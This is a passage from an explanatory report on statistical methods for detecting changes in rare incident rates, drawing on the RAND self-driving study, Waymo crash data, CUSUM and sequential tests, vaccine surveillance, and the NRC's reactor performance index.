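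| Past exposure relative to new exposure | Past exposure needed, million hours | New exposure needed, million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 107 | 10.7 |
| Twice | 30 | 15 |
| Equal | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 15 | 30 |
| One tenth | 11 | 113 |

If the periods before and after the change are equally long, the service needs five years of records from each, compared with two and a quarter years after the change when the baseline is known. If the past record is ten times as long as the new one, the new exposure needed falls to 10.7 million hours, not far above the nine million needed with a known baseline.

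The last row is discouraging for young systems. If a system's past record is so short that it was likely to contain fewer than about 11 incidents, even ten times as much new exposure does not give 80% power, because new data cannot make up for the short record.

The smaller of the two records generally limits the precision of the comparison. Waymo's statisticians showed this using a record of 34 crashes in which an airbag inflated, over 71.1 million driverless miles. They kept that record fixed and varied the number of miles in the human driving record they compared it with. Extending the human record beyond 100 million miles made almost no difference to the uncertainty.

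An operator who skips the conditional test and treats last year's count as exact will have a higher false-alarm probability than intended. If the service's true average stays at four incidents a year, that probability is about 12%, instead of the intended maximum of 5%. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, found a larger effect in a related problem, testing whether the mix of inputs to an AI system has changed. With five categories of input and samples of equal size, treating the older sample as exact raised the false-alarm probability from 5% to about 31%.

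### The RAND study of self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. By then, Google's test fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. That was too little driving to compare the fleet's rate of injuries or deaths with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough. They used American rates for 2013 as the human benchmark and did three calculations for each kind of event.

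| What the miles should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The value of the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
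| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the human death rate. For the second row, Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires 96 events, whatever their rate. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the mileages in the injury column are about 70 times smaller.

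Secondary accounts, such as Young's *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), often give the last calculation for deaths as 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Both numbers are in the RAND report. At 5 billion miles, a fleet with exactly the expected number of deaths would just pass the test. But the actual number will exceed the expected one about half the time, so a fleet that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock then raised the power to 80%, which takes 11.3 billion miles, and used that result in their summary.

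Young also objected that the RAND calculation relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair in general but hardly affects this result, because a fleet that is 20% safer would still have about 99 deaths in 11.3 billion miles. Young's method, which handles zero to ten fatal crashes, required only millions of miles for fleets in the United States and China. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who calculated 275 million miles for a fleet without any deaths and billions for proving a modest improvement.

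Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

They called even these figures optimistic because they had treated the human rate as known. A single year's deaths give only an estimate of that rate, and many injuries and crashes never enter the official statistics. The death rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. When the human rate is uncertain, detecting a difference means comparing two estimated rates, which takes more miles.

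The RAND study addressed whether a new system is better than an old one. Detecting that a system has become worse takes similar distances. For a fleet that starts at the human death rate, the baseline count of 9 for a doubling corresponds to about 830 million miles, and the count of 170 for a 20% rise corresponds to about 16 billion miles.

### What Waymo's miles can and cannot show

RAND's imaginary fleet would cover 22 million miles a year. In June, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its cars cover RAND's annual distance in less than six weeks. Waymo's latest figures, announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through the end of June.

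Over that distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or 55 fewer crashes. That works out to about 58 such crashes expected for human drivers and about three for Waymo's cars. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be about two in a billion trillion.

The conclusion holds even though three is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the average count runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and even 8.8 is only 15% of the benchmark figure of 58. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to erase the difference. An error that large seems very unlikely, even though the human and driverless data come from different reporting systems. The count of three could grow a little, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it cannot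 get the police report in time.

An independent study of less severe crashes by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also supports a benefit. It covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Driverless cars often travel empty, which complicates comparisons of injuries but not of crashes. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in the share that injured someone.

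Deaths alone are still too rare for a comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles in its service areas to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and that it evaluates a benchmark only when a prior power analysis indicates that a significant result is possible. At the RAND report's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would still have a 5% chance of none.

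Waymo's serious-injury record clearly shows a benefit over human drivers, but it is nearly useless for detecting a rise in Waymo's own rate. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about one per 90 million miles. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes a little over nine times that distance, roughly 820 million miles, or about four years at 4 million miles a week. This estimate comes from applying the fixed-exposure test to Waymo's figures; Waymo does not publish it. The benefit is easier to detect because the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's, whereas a doubling is a rate ratio of only 2.

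The four-year estimate is uncertain because the baseline includes only three crashes. Detecting a doubling would take about 280 million miles if the true average over the baseline period was 8.8 crashes, and about 4 billion miles if it was 0.6. At the current pace, driving that far would take between 16 months and 19 years. A growing fleet would shorten these times.

An analyst who accounted for uncertainty in the baseline would need to see a large increase before raising an alarm. Suppose Waymo drives another 271.3 million miles, which would take about 16 months. With three crashes in the first period, the conditional test would detect a rise only if the second has at least ten crashes. If the true rate doubled from three to six crashes per period, the chance of ten or more would be 8%.

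A short period without incidents is weak evidence that the rate has not risen, as the most recent quarter shows. Waymo's rounded figures imply about three serious-injury crashes by the end of March 2026 and still about three by the end of June, after another 51 million miles. The chance of a quarter without such a crash was 57% at the old rate and would have been 32% at twice that rate.

Such a doubling would not change the comparison with human drivers much, since Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark. But it could matter a lot for a safety case that relied on the lower rate. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then uses the comparison with human drivers as a check after deployment.

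A rise in less severe crashes can be detected much sooner. Waymo's cars have 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, about 60 times their rate of serious-injury crashes. Detecting a doubling of the any-injury rate would take about 13.5 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in three and a half weeks.

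## How soon can continuous monitoring raise an alarm?

With continuous monitoring methods, the operator of the hypothetical service can expect to detect a doubling of the incident rate after roughly four to nine million hours, depending mainly on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. The fixed-exposure test takes nine million hours, and the operator is not allowed to check the count before then.

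### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An operator who does not want to wait could simply repeat a 5% test every quarter. If each test used only that quarter's incidents and had exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years, or 20 tests, would be

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The service would do somewhat better because incidents come in whole numbers. Its alarm count for one quarter is four, which gives a false-alarm probability of 1.9%. Twenty such tests still produce at least one false alarm 32% of the time.

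If the operator tests the whole record each quarter instead, false alarms accumulate more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. The chance of having had a false alarm is 5% after one year, 9% after two and 11% after three, and it keeps rising. More frequent tests make it rise faster. If the operator tests after every incident, a first incident within 51,000 hours is significant at the 5% level on its own. The chance of one that early is 5%, so the chance of a false alarm reaches the full 5% allowed within the first five days.

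### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows for constant checking. It compares how probable the record is under two hypotheses, that the rate is at its baseline and that it has risen by a chosen ratio r. After k incidents in an exposure with baseline count m, the Poisson formula gives

likelihood ratio = r^k · e^(−(r − 1)m)

The logarithm is easier to work with, because it turns the ratio into a running score:

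score = k · ln r − (r − 1) · m

For a suspected doubling of the service's rate, each incident adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, and each million hours subtracts 1. The test stops when the score reaches an upper or a lower boundary. For a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, Wald's approximations put the upper boundary at ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. At that score, the record is 16 times as probable under a doubled rate as under the baseline. The lower boundary is ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56, and if the score reaches it, the operator concludes that the rate has not doubled.

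If the rate has doubled, the service has an average of two incidents per million hours, so the score rises by an average of 2 × 0.69 − 1 = 0.39 per million hours. At the baseline rate, it falls by an average of 0.31. By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 4.9 million hours if the rate has doubled and 4.4 million if it is still at the baseline. This is around half the exposure that the fixed-exposure test requires for the same error limits.

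The lower boundary makes the test awkward for a service that stays in operation, because the test ends when the score reaches −1.56, and the rate could still double the following month.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses the same score but has no lower boundary. When the score falls to zero, it stays there until the next incident. Page introduced the CUSUM in the 1950s, and Lucas adapted it to Poisson counts in 1985. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022), a method for finding gamma-ray bursts in satellite data, builds on their work.

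The table follows an invented incident history for the service, with an alarm threshold of 3.

| Time of incident, million hours | Score just before | Score just after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4.3 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 4.8 | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| 5.0 | 1.08 | 1.77 |
| 5.4 | 1.37 | 2.07 |
| 6.1 | 1.37 | 2.06 |
| 6.3 | 1.86 | 2.55 |
| 6.5 | 2.35 | 3.05 (alarm) |

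Without the reset, the chart would not have raised an alarm, because the quiet early period would have pulled the score down and the tenth incident would have brought it to only 0.43. An ordinary test of the whole record would not have raised one either, since ten or more incidents occur 12% of the time when the baseline count is 6.5. The score last left zero at 4.0 million hours, which suggests that the rate rose around then and makes that a sensible place to start looking for a cause.

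The detection delay is the exposure that passes between a rise in the rate and the alarm. After the rate rises by the ratio r, each baseline count of exposure brings r incidents on average. Each of them adds ln r to the score, while the exposure itself subtracts r − 1. The score therefore climbs by r ln r − r + 1 per baseline count, and

approximate delay = threshold / (r ln r − r + 1)

If the incident rate doubles, the denominator is 0.386, so a threshold of 3 gives a delay of 7.8 baseline counts, or 7.8 million hours for the service.

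A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. The exact averages below assume that the score is at zero when the rate doubles.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Delay for a doubling, by the formula | Delay for a doubling, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 million hours (5 years) | 5.2 million hours | 3.5 million hours |
| 3 | 69 million hours (17 years) | 7.8 million hours | 5.9 million hours |
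| 4 | 207 million hours (52 years) | 10.4 million hours | 8.4 million hours |

The formula overestimates the delay by about two million hours because it ignores the resets, which keep the score from falling below zero during an unlucky quiet spell. But it gets the trade-off between false alarms and delay about right. Raising the threshold by one point roughly triples the time to a false alarm and adds about 2.5 million hours, or seven to eight months, to the delay.

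The average time to a false alarm can make an early one seem less likely than it is. False alarms come at irregular intervals, so even with an average of 17 years, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of one within the first five years.

### Timing the gaps between incidents

Some charts plot the exposure between one incident and the next instead of the number of incidents per quarter. They are useful for rare events because the operator does not have to divide the record into periods, and dividing it can hide a cluster. For example, three incidents at the end of March and three at the start of April would give each quarter a count of three, below the alarm count of four.

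But one short gap between incidents is weak evidence that the rate has risen. At the service's baseline rate, 5% of gaps are shorter than 51,000 hours, and if the rate doubles, only about 10% are. A chart that waits for several incidents does better. If it raises an alarm when the next four incidents all occur within 1.37 million hours, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 29% chance of detecting a doubling.

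The best way to use the gaps between incidents is to add them up in a CUSUM chart. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) cites some of the literature on these charts. A gap of x million hours changes the service's score by 0.69 − x. This is the Poisson CUSUM read at each incident, so an operator who already keeps one gains nothing from a separate chart of gaps.

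### Tests that are valid whenever they stop

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. If a false alarm would be very disruptive, perhaps because it means withdrawing the service, an operator may prefer to limit the chance of ever having one.

The likelihood ratio without resets makes this possible. For a suspected doubling of the incident rate, it starts at 1, doubles with each incident and shrinks steadily in between. If the rate is still at its baseline, the gains and losses balance on average, as they do for a gambler who places fair bets. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that such a gambler has at most an even chance of doubling their money, whether in a single bet or at any point in a whole sequence of them.

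By Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, the operator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20, or equivalently when the score reaches ln 20 = 3.0. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's result as extending an older inequality for single bets so that it holds at all times at once. The operator can therefore check every minute, stop for any reason and resume later while keeping the false-alarm probability at or below 5%.

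The threshold of 20 is slightly too strict, because an incident usually pushes the ratio past 20 instead of exactly to it. For the service, the chance of ever having a false alarm is 4.0%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold when the analyst can calculate such probabilities. A threshold of about 16 would raise the service's false-alarm probability to 5%. Committing in advance to a final date would allow an even lower threshold.

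If the service's rate is double the baseline from the first day, the test with a threshold of 20 takes about 8.4 million hours on average to raise the alarm, and it is certain to raise it eventually. It takes much longer when the rise comes late, because five years at the baseline rate lower the score by about six points, and after a doubling the score takes another four years to recover them. The test therefore suits a new version that may have been worse from its release, but the CUSUM is better for a rise that could come at any time.

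The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is another option for detecting rises that start late. It adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting time, while the CUSUM uses only the largest one. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites theoretical work from 1985 in which the CUSUM detected changes faster when they occurred at the very beginning, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when they followed a long stable period.

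### When the size of the rise is unknown

All these scores require the operator to choose a rate ratio in advance, and a poor choice can make alarms slow and uninformative. The service's CUSUM for a doubling climbs on average only if the true rate ratio is above 1.44, because at 1.44 incidents per million hours, the points added for incidents equal the 1 point subtracted for exposure. After a 20% rise, the chart with a threshold of 3 takes 30 million hours on average to raise an alarm. It raises a false alarm every 69 million hours even without a rise, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a 20% rise.

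Researchers who monitored vaccines in the United States ran into this problem in the early 2000s. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalled that they monitored a new childhood vaccine with two of Wald's tests, one for a 20% increase in risk and one for a doubling, and that the tests gave opposite results. The same could happen with the service. With 12 incidents in 10 million hours, the score for a doubling is −1.7, low enough to conclude from Wald's test that there is no rise, while the score for a 20% rise is slightly positive.

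One remedy is to run several charts, each for a different ratio, but they still lose power if the true ratio is far from all of the chosen values (*Poisson-FOCuS*). *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a chart for comparing failure rates between hospitals, instead estimates the size of the rise from the data as they arrive.

The operator can also average several likelihood ratios, say for rate ratios of 1.5, 2 and 5, and raise the alarm when the average reaches 20. An average of fair bets is also a fair bet, so Ville's inequality still applies. At worst, one of the three ratios has to reach 60 by itself, which requires 1.1 extra points of score. This lengthens the delay by at most 2.8 million hours for a doubling and by less than 300,000 hours for a fivefold rise.

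Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved the vaccine researchers' problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At every check, it uses whichever rate ratio above 1 fits the record best, namely the observed count k divided by the baseline count m. The score becomes

score = k · ln(k/m) − (k − m)

and is zero if there are no more incidents than expected. Because the test picks the most incriminating ratio after seeing the data, it needs a higher threshold than 3.0. The operator must also set a limit on how long the monitoring will last. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated exact thresholds for a 5% false-alarm probability. The threshold is 3.63 if monitoring ends at a baseline count of 20, and 4.32 if it ends at 1,000.

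At its baseline rate, the service averages 20 incidents every five years. The table compares the MaxSPRT with a single test at the end of five years.

| True rate ratio | Power of one test after 5 years | Power of the MaxSPRT | Average exposure when the MaxSPRT raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 45% | 8.7 million hours |
| 2 | 97% | 92% | 7.0 million hours |
| 3 | over 99% | over 99% | 2.7 million hours |
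| 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 280,000 hours |

When the incident rate doubles, the MaxSPRT has five percentage points less power but usually raises the alarm about three years earlier. That trade-off seems good when users are at risk. It is worse for a 50% rise, which the test misses more than half the time.

In its basic form, the test can raise an alarm after a single incident if that incident comes early enough, which for the service means within about 9,900 hours. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three incidents before an alarm allows a lower threshold later. For a doubling of the incident rate, this raises power from 92% to 94% and cuts the average exposure from 7.0 to 6.6 million hours. They recommended a minimum of three to six incidents. The operator should still check the data just as often. In another paper, Silva and Kulldorff concluded that a surveillance system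 should get data as frequently as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

### The MaxSPRT in vaccine surveillance

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health-care organisations that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has used the MaxSPRT for weekly monitoring since the mid-2000s. Analysts compare the number of cases of a particular illness after vaccination with the number expected from past rates.

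*Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) gave the method its first trial, using past records of the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield. The vaccine came into use in the United States in late 1998, and the manufacturer withdrew it the next year because it could cause intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. The study applied the method to the records week by week, with a limit of five expected cases and a threshold of 3.3. The score crossed the threshold after the 16th week, in May 1999. Doctors' voluntary reports were beginning to reveal the problem at about the same time, so the test would not have raised the alarm much sooner, but it would have supplied a proper comparison with the expected rate.

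Lieu and colleagues also showed how quickly evidence of a rise in a rare illness weakens when no more cases appear. While they monitored a new meningitis vaccine, one case of low platelet count appeared by week 12, when they expected 0.083 cases. The score was 1.58, below the alarm threshold of 2.86. A second case that week would have raised the score to 4.45 and set off an alarm. Instead, no more cases appeared, and by week 52 the expected count had grown to 0.253 and the score had fallen to 0.63.

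The more worrying illness with that vaccine was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis. No cases appeared after 119,972 doses, and Davis wrote that the lack of a signal reassured federal agencies and helped vaccination to continue. But the statistical evidence was weak, because only 0.18 cases were expected. Even if the vaccine had multiplied the risk by ten, there would have been a 17% chance of seeing none. Davis acknowledged that a firm answer would require a much larger study.

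#### Signals that proved real

Monitoring had its clearest success with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In the week of 11 February 2007, after 25,779 doses, the monitors had counted 59 seizures where they expected 38, according to Pediatric News (2008). The MaxSPRT formula gives a score of about 5 for these figures, which exceeds even the threshold for a baseline count of 1,000.

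The follow-up study, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, compared 83,107 children who received the combined vaccine with 376,354 who received the same protection from two separate injections on the same day. Seizures seven to ten days after vaccination were 1.98 times as common with the combined vaccine (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 doses. By then, the government's vaccine advisers had already stopped recommending the combined vaccine over separate injections.

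This signal came about a year after the first monitored doses because seizures in small children are fairly common. A baseline count of 38 is close to what the fixed-exposure test requires for a rise of this size (31 for a rate ratio of 1.5).

With Rotarix, a later rotavirus vaccine, the illness was rarer and the rise was larger. Weintraub (2013), in *Rotavirus Vaccines and Intussusception in the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, reported six intussusceptions within a week of vaccination, where past rates predicted 0.716. The test score was 7.47, above the alarm threshold of 2.57. After five years and 207,955 doses, the expected count was still less than one, and the test could raise an alarm only because the rate was about eight times the baseline. A comparison based on cases that reviewers had confirmed from medical charts estimated that the risk with Rotarix was nine times the risk with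 another rotavirus vaccine. With so few cases, the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 104.

#### Signals that proved false

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviews three years in which the network monitored five vaccines for five to seven illnesses each. The investigators found nine of the ten signals to be spurious, and the tenth led to a change in national policy.

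Chance alone would probably not produce nine false signals. Testing each pairing of vaccine and illness once at the 5% level would involve 25 to 35 tests and produce one or two false signals. Yih and colleagues listed chance among the causes, along with imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded illnesses, miscoded records and unsuitable comparison groups. A sequential test controls only errors from random variation around a correct baseline. If the service's baseline is too low, the score will drift upwards and the CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm, however carefully the operator sets the threshold.

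A trial of the MaxSPRT on drugs had better results. The review *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues applied the method to six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as harmless controls.

Revised records can cause errors too. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the data behind earlier tests never change. That assumption fails when an operator reclassifies an old incident or receives an incident report months late.

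A more recent false alarm, which the CDC announced in January 2023, concerned strokes after a Covid-19 booster in people aged 65 and over. Analysts had compared strokes in the first three weeks after vaccination with those in the next three. Shimabukuro (2023) reported in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* that the rate ratio had fallen from 1.92 to 1.26 by April, and that people with the booster had no more strokes than similar people without it (a ratio of 1.01). The later three weeks seem to have had unusually few strokes, which made the baseline too low. Su (2025), in *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation*, confirmed that follow-up analyses had found no increased risk.

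Some decline in the observed incident rate after an alarm is normal even when the rise is real, because the alarm goes off when the count is high, and part of a high count is usually chance. For the same reason, the rate ratio at the moment of the alarm tends to overstate the size of the rise.

### What continuous monitoring saves

The fairest comparison for the CUSUM is the fixed-exposure test repeated in consecutive blocks of nine million hours. The repeated test would raise a false alarm about every 54 years on average, close to the 52 years for the CUSUM with a threshold of 4. If the rate doubled at a random point within a block, the repeated test would take about 11.4 million hours on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM would take at most 8.4 million, about a quarter less.

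Checking every second instead of every quarter removes only the wait for the next check. A better score could not remove the rest of the delay, because at a rate ratio of r, each baseline count of exposure supplies at most r ln r − r + 1 of evidence on average. For a doubling, that is 0.386. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and is certain to catch a doubling eventually. Even if the rate has doubled from the first day, the test needs an average of at least ln 20 / 0.386, or 7.8, baseline counts of exposure to raise an alarm.

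The same minimum is 0.7 baseline counts for a fivefold rise and about 160 for a 20% rise. As with the fixed-exposure test, a safer system takes proportionally longer to accumulate these counts. At any baseline rate, a test that achieves the minimum for a doubling raises the alarm after about 16 incidents on average, half of which would not have happened without the rise.

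## Can prior knowledge reduce the exposure needed?

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the exposure needed to show that a rate is low, if that knowledge already suggests a low rate. It helps less with detecting a rise. An operator who is very sure of the baseline rate needs more evidence before concluding that the rate has changed, and detection gets faster only if the operator also knows something about when or how it might change.

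Bayesian methods express such knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown rate. The analyst combines the prior with the field data to get a posterior. Unlike a classical confidence bound, the posterior gives a probability that this particular service's rate is below a limit.

### Updating a gamma prior

The usual prior for an incident rate is a gamma distribution. It has a shape a and an exposure b, and it works like an earlier record of a incidents in b million hours, with a mean of a/b. If the service then has k incidents in t million hours, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and exposure b + t. Its mean is

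posterior mean = (a + k)/(b + t)

Suppose two operators both expect one incident per million hours. One has a weak prior of shape 1, equivalent to having seen one incident in a million hours, while the other has a strong prior of shape 10, equivalent to having seen ten incidents in ten million hours.

| Incidents per million hours | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound before any operation | 3.00 | 1.57 |
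| 95% upper bound after 3 million hours without incidents | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Posterior mean after 6 incidents in 3 million hours | 1.75 | 1.23 |

A doubled rate would produce six incidents in three million hours on average. With the weak prior, six incidents move the estimate most of the way to two and the operator would give a 61% chance that the rate is above 1.5, whereas with the strong prior the estimate hardly moves and that chance is only 18%. If incidents kept arriving at the doubled rate, the strong-prior estimate would take 30 million hours, or seven and a half years, to reach 1.75.

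With the strong prior, the estimated rate is just as slow to fall when no incidents occur. Supporting a limit of one incident per million hours takes two million incident-free hours with the weak prior and 5.7 million with the strong prior, compared with three million by the rule of three. So a confident prior reduces the exposure needed only if it also favours rates below the limit. If the strong prior had a mean of 0.5 instead of 1, its 95% bound would be 0.79 incidents per million hours before the service had run at all.

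The gamma calculation assumes a constant rate, so it estimates an average over the old and new hours together, even if the strong prior accurately summarizes ten million hours of past operation. An operator who suspects that the rate has changed needs a model that allows it to change.

### A rate that can change

In a change-point model, the rate may change at an unknown time. A simple version for the service starts at one incident per million hours and assumes that, in each quarter, there is a small probability q that the rate doubles for good. After a quarter with k incidents, the operator updates the odds that the doubling has already happened:

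new odds = (old odds + q)/(1 − q) × 2^k/e

The fraction accounts for a possible doubling at the start of that quarter. The expression 2^k/e is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test for one million hours. When q is very small, the odds are proportional to the Shiryaev–Roberts score.

Suppose the service has one incident in each of its first ten quarters and two in each quarter after that. The table shows the probability that the rate has doubled.

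| Assumed chance of a doubling, per quarter | After 3 quarters with two incidents | After 8 quarters with two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 20% |
| 2% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 72% | 97% |

With a 2% chance per quarter, the estimated current rate after three of these quarters is 1.25, about the same as with the strong gamma prior. But it reaches 1.75 after eight quarters instead of 30, because the model can assign the quiet early years to a different period.

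The table also shows how much the answer depends on q, which the operator has to choose. But the model can include knowledge that a gamma prior can't represent. If the operator knows that a staffing cut took effect at the start of the eleventh quarter, and thinks there was a 20% chance that it doubled the rate, the probability after three quarters rises from 25% to 53%.

### The nuclear index

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index, whose trial at 20 reactor units exposed the "invalid" and "insensitive" indicators, handles change more crudely. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) designed it to use only the latest 12 quarters of data. Each calculation starts from the same prior, so a long good record cannot build up and outweigh recent failures.

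The index estimates how much a safety system's recent failures and downtime have raised the yearly frequency of reactor core damage. For failures, it subtracts the baseline from the posterior mean for each type of component and multiplies the difference by the component's importance for core damage. If the total exceeds one in a million per year, the system moves from green to white, the first of three warning levels.

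The agency's staff had compared three ways of estimating current performance. Raw failure counts, with no prior, gave too many false alarms. A prior based on how much long-term failure rates vary across the industry tended to miss large declines in performance, because it gave them little probability. The staff chose a compromise called a constrained non-informative prior, which has the industry average as its mean and otherwise contains as little information as possible. For a failure rate, this is a gamma distribution with shape one half, which is weaker than the weak prior above.

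For example, a group of components might be expected to fail 0.4 times in three years. If one failure occurs, the raw count implies a rate 2.5 times the average. The chosen prior reduces that estimate to (0.5 + 1)/(0.5 + 0.4), or 1.7 times the average, and a prior of shape 10 would reduce it to 1.06 times.

#### The added limits

Even with the damping, one failure could turn some systems white. The staff estimated that 17% to 24% of the systems in the trial had at least one component for which a single failure was enough. At the Palo Verde 2 reactor, a feedwater pump failed to start once, which raised the index to three times the white threshold, although the system normally had about 0.4 failures in three years. A system with that average has at least one failure in a third of three-year periods.

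Under the cap, the most significant failure can add at most half the white threshold to the index. With the cap, Palo Verde 2 stayed green. At Braidwood 1, where a diesel-driven pump failed three times within a year, the index turned white at the third failure instead of the second.

The backstop turns a system white after a fixed number of failures, however unimportant the component. To set that number, the staff collected 2,388 estimates of failure rates at individual plants. Only 30 were more than five times the industry average, which the staff counted as degraded. They then chose the smallest number of failures for which at most 1% of normal cases would trigger an alarm and at most 5% of alarms would be false. The result was roughly 4.65 times the expected number of failures, plus 4.2.

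#### False alarms and missed declines

The staff simulated the index with components whose performance stayed within its baseline range. Without the added limits, 4.35% of the system indicators were white. The cap reduced this to 2.75%, and the backstop raised it to 2.85%. If the five indicators for each unit are independent, about one healthy unit in seven would have at least one white indicator at any given time.

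The 2005 report discusses missed declines but gives no such figure for them. Judging by its numbers, the backstop probably misses most of them. At San Onofre 2, seawater pumps failed six times in two years, one short of their backstop of seven. Under the staff's formula, a backstop of seven corresponds to 0.5 to 0.7 expected failures in three years. The chance of six or more failures at the industry-average rate would be less than 1 in 10,000, yet the indicator stayed green. Pumps failing at five times the average rate would reach seven failures in three years about 1% to 7% of the time. The backstop is this high because the staff treated any rate up to five times the average as normal.

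The staff described San Onofre's result as "near-white" and thought it showed the backstop working as intended. That judgment seems too generous for an indicator meant to reveal declining performance, although these pumps contributed little to the risk of core damage.

The staff's preferred long-term solution was a mixture prior, which assumes that a component is in either a normal or a degraded state. They considered it promising but had not yet chosen its parameters. For the hypothetical service, suppose the rate is either at the baseline or, with a prior probability of 30/2,388, five times higher. The probability of the degraded state is then 13% after nine incidents in three million hours, 43% after ten and 95% after twelve. One stray incident therefore has almost no effect on the probability, but a cluster raises it quickly. The same prior would be useless for detecting a doubling, because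 six incidents, the number expected if the rate doubled, give the degraded state a probability of only 0.1%.

The index remained in use after the trial. In its *Inspection Manual*, the NRC tells inspectors to check the data behind the index, except at new reactors with passive safety systems, such as the AP1000, where the index is not valid.

### Using the worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

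The NRC could at least base its prior on industry records, but the developer of a new kind of system has to invent most of the distribution. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below some value, but rarely has grounds for choosing the exact shape of a gamma curve. When the field data contain few or no failures, that arbitrary shape can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to choose a shape for the prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists the kinds of belief that can be used in the method, including confidence that the failure probability is below some bound, that it is exactly zero, or that the system would pass a given number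 of tests.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND study's question about self-driving cars. In its example, a developer aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Before road tests, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets this goal, perhaps because a simple, separately verified safety system can stop the car when the main software fails. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a death rate below 1 in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines can always fail. The method assumes nothing else about the prior.

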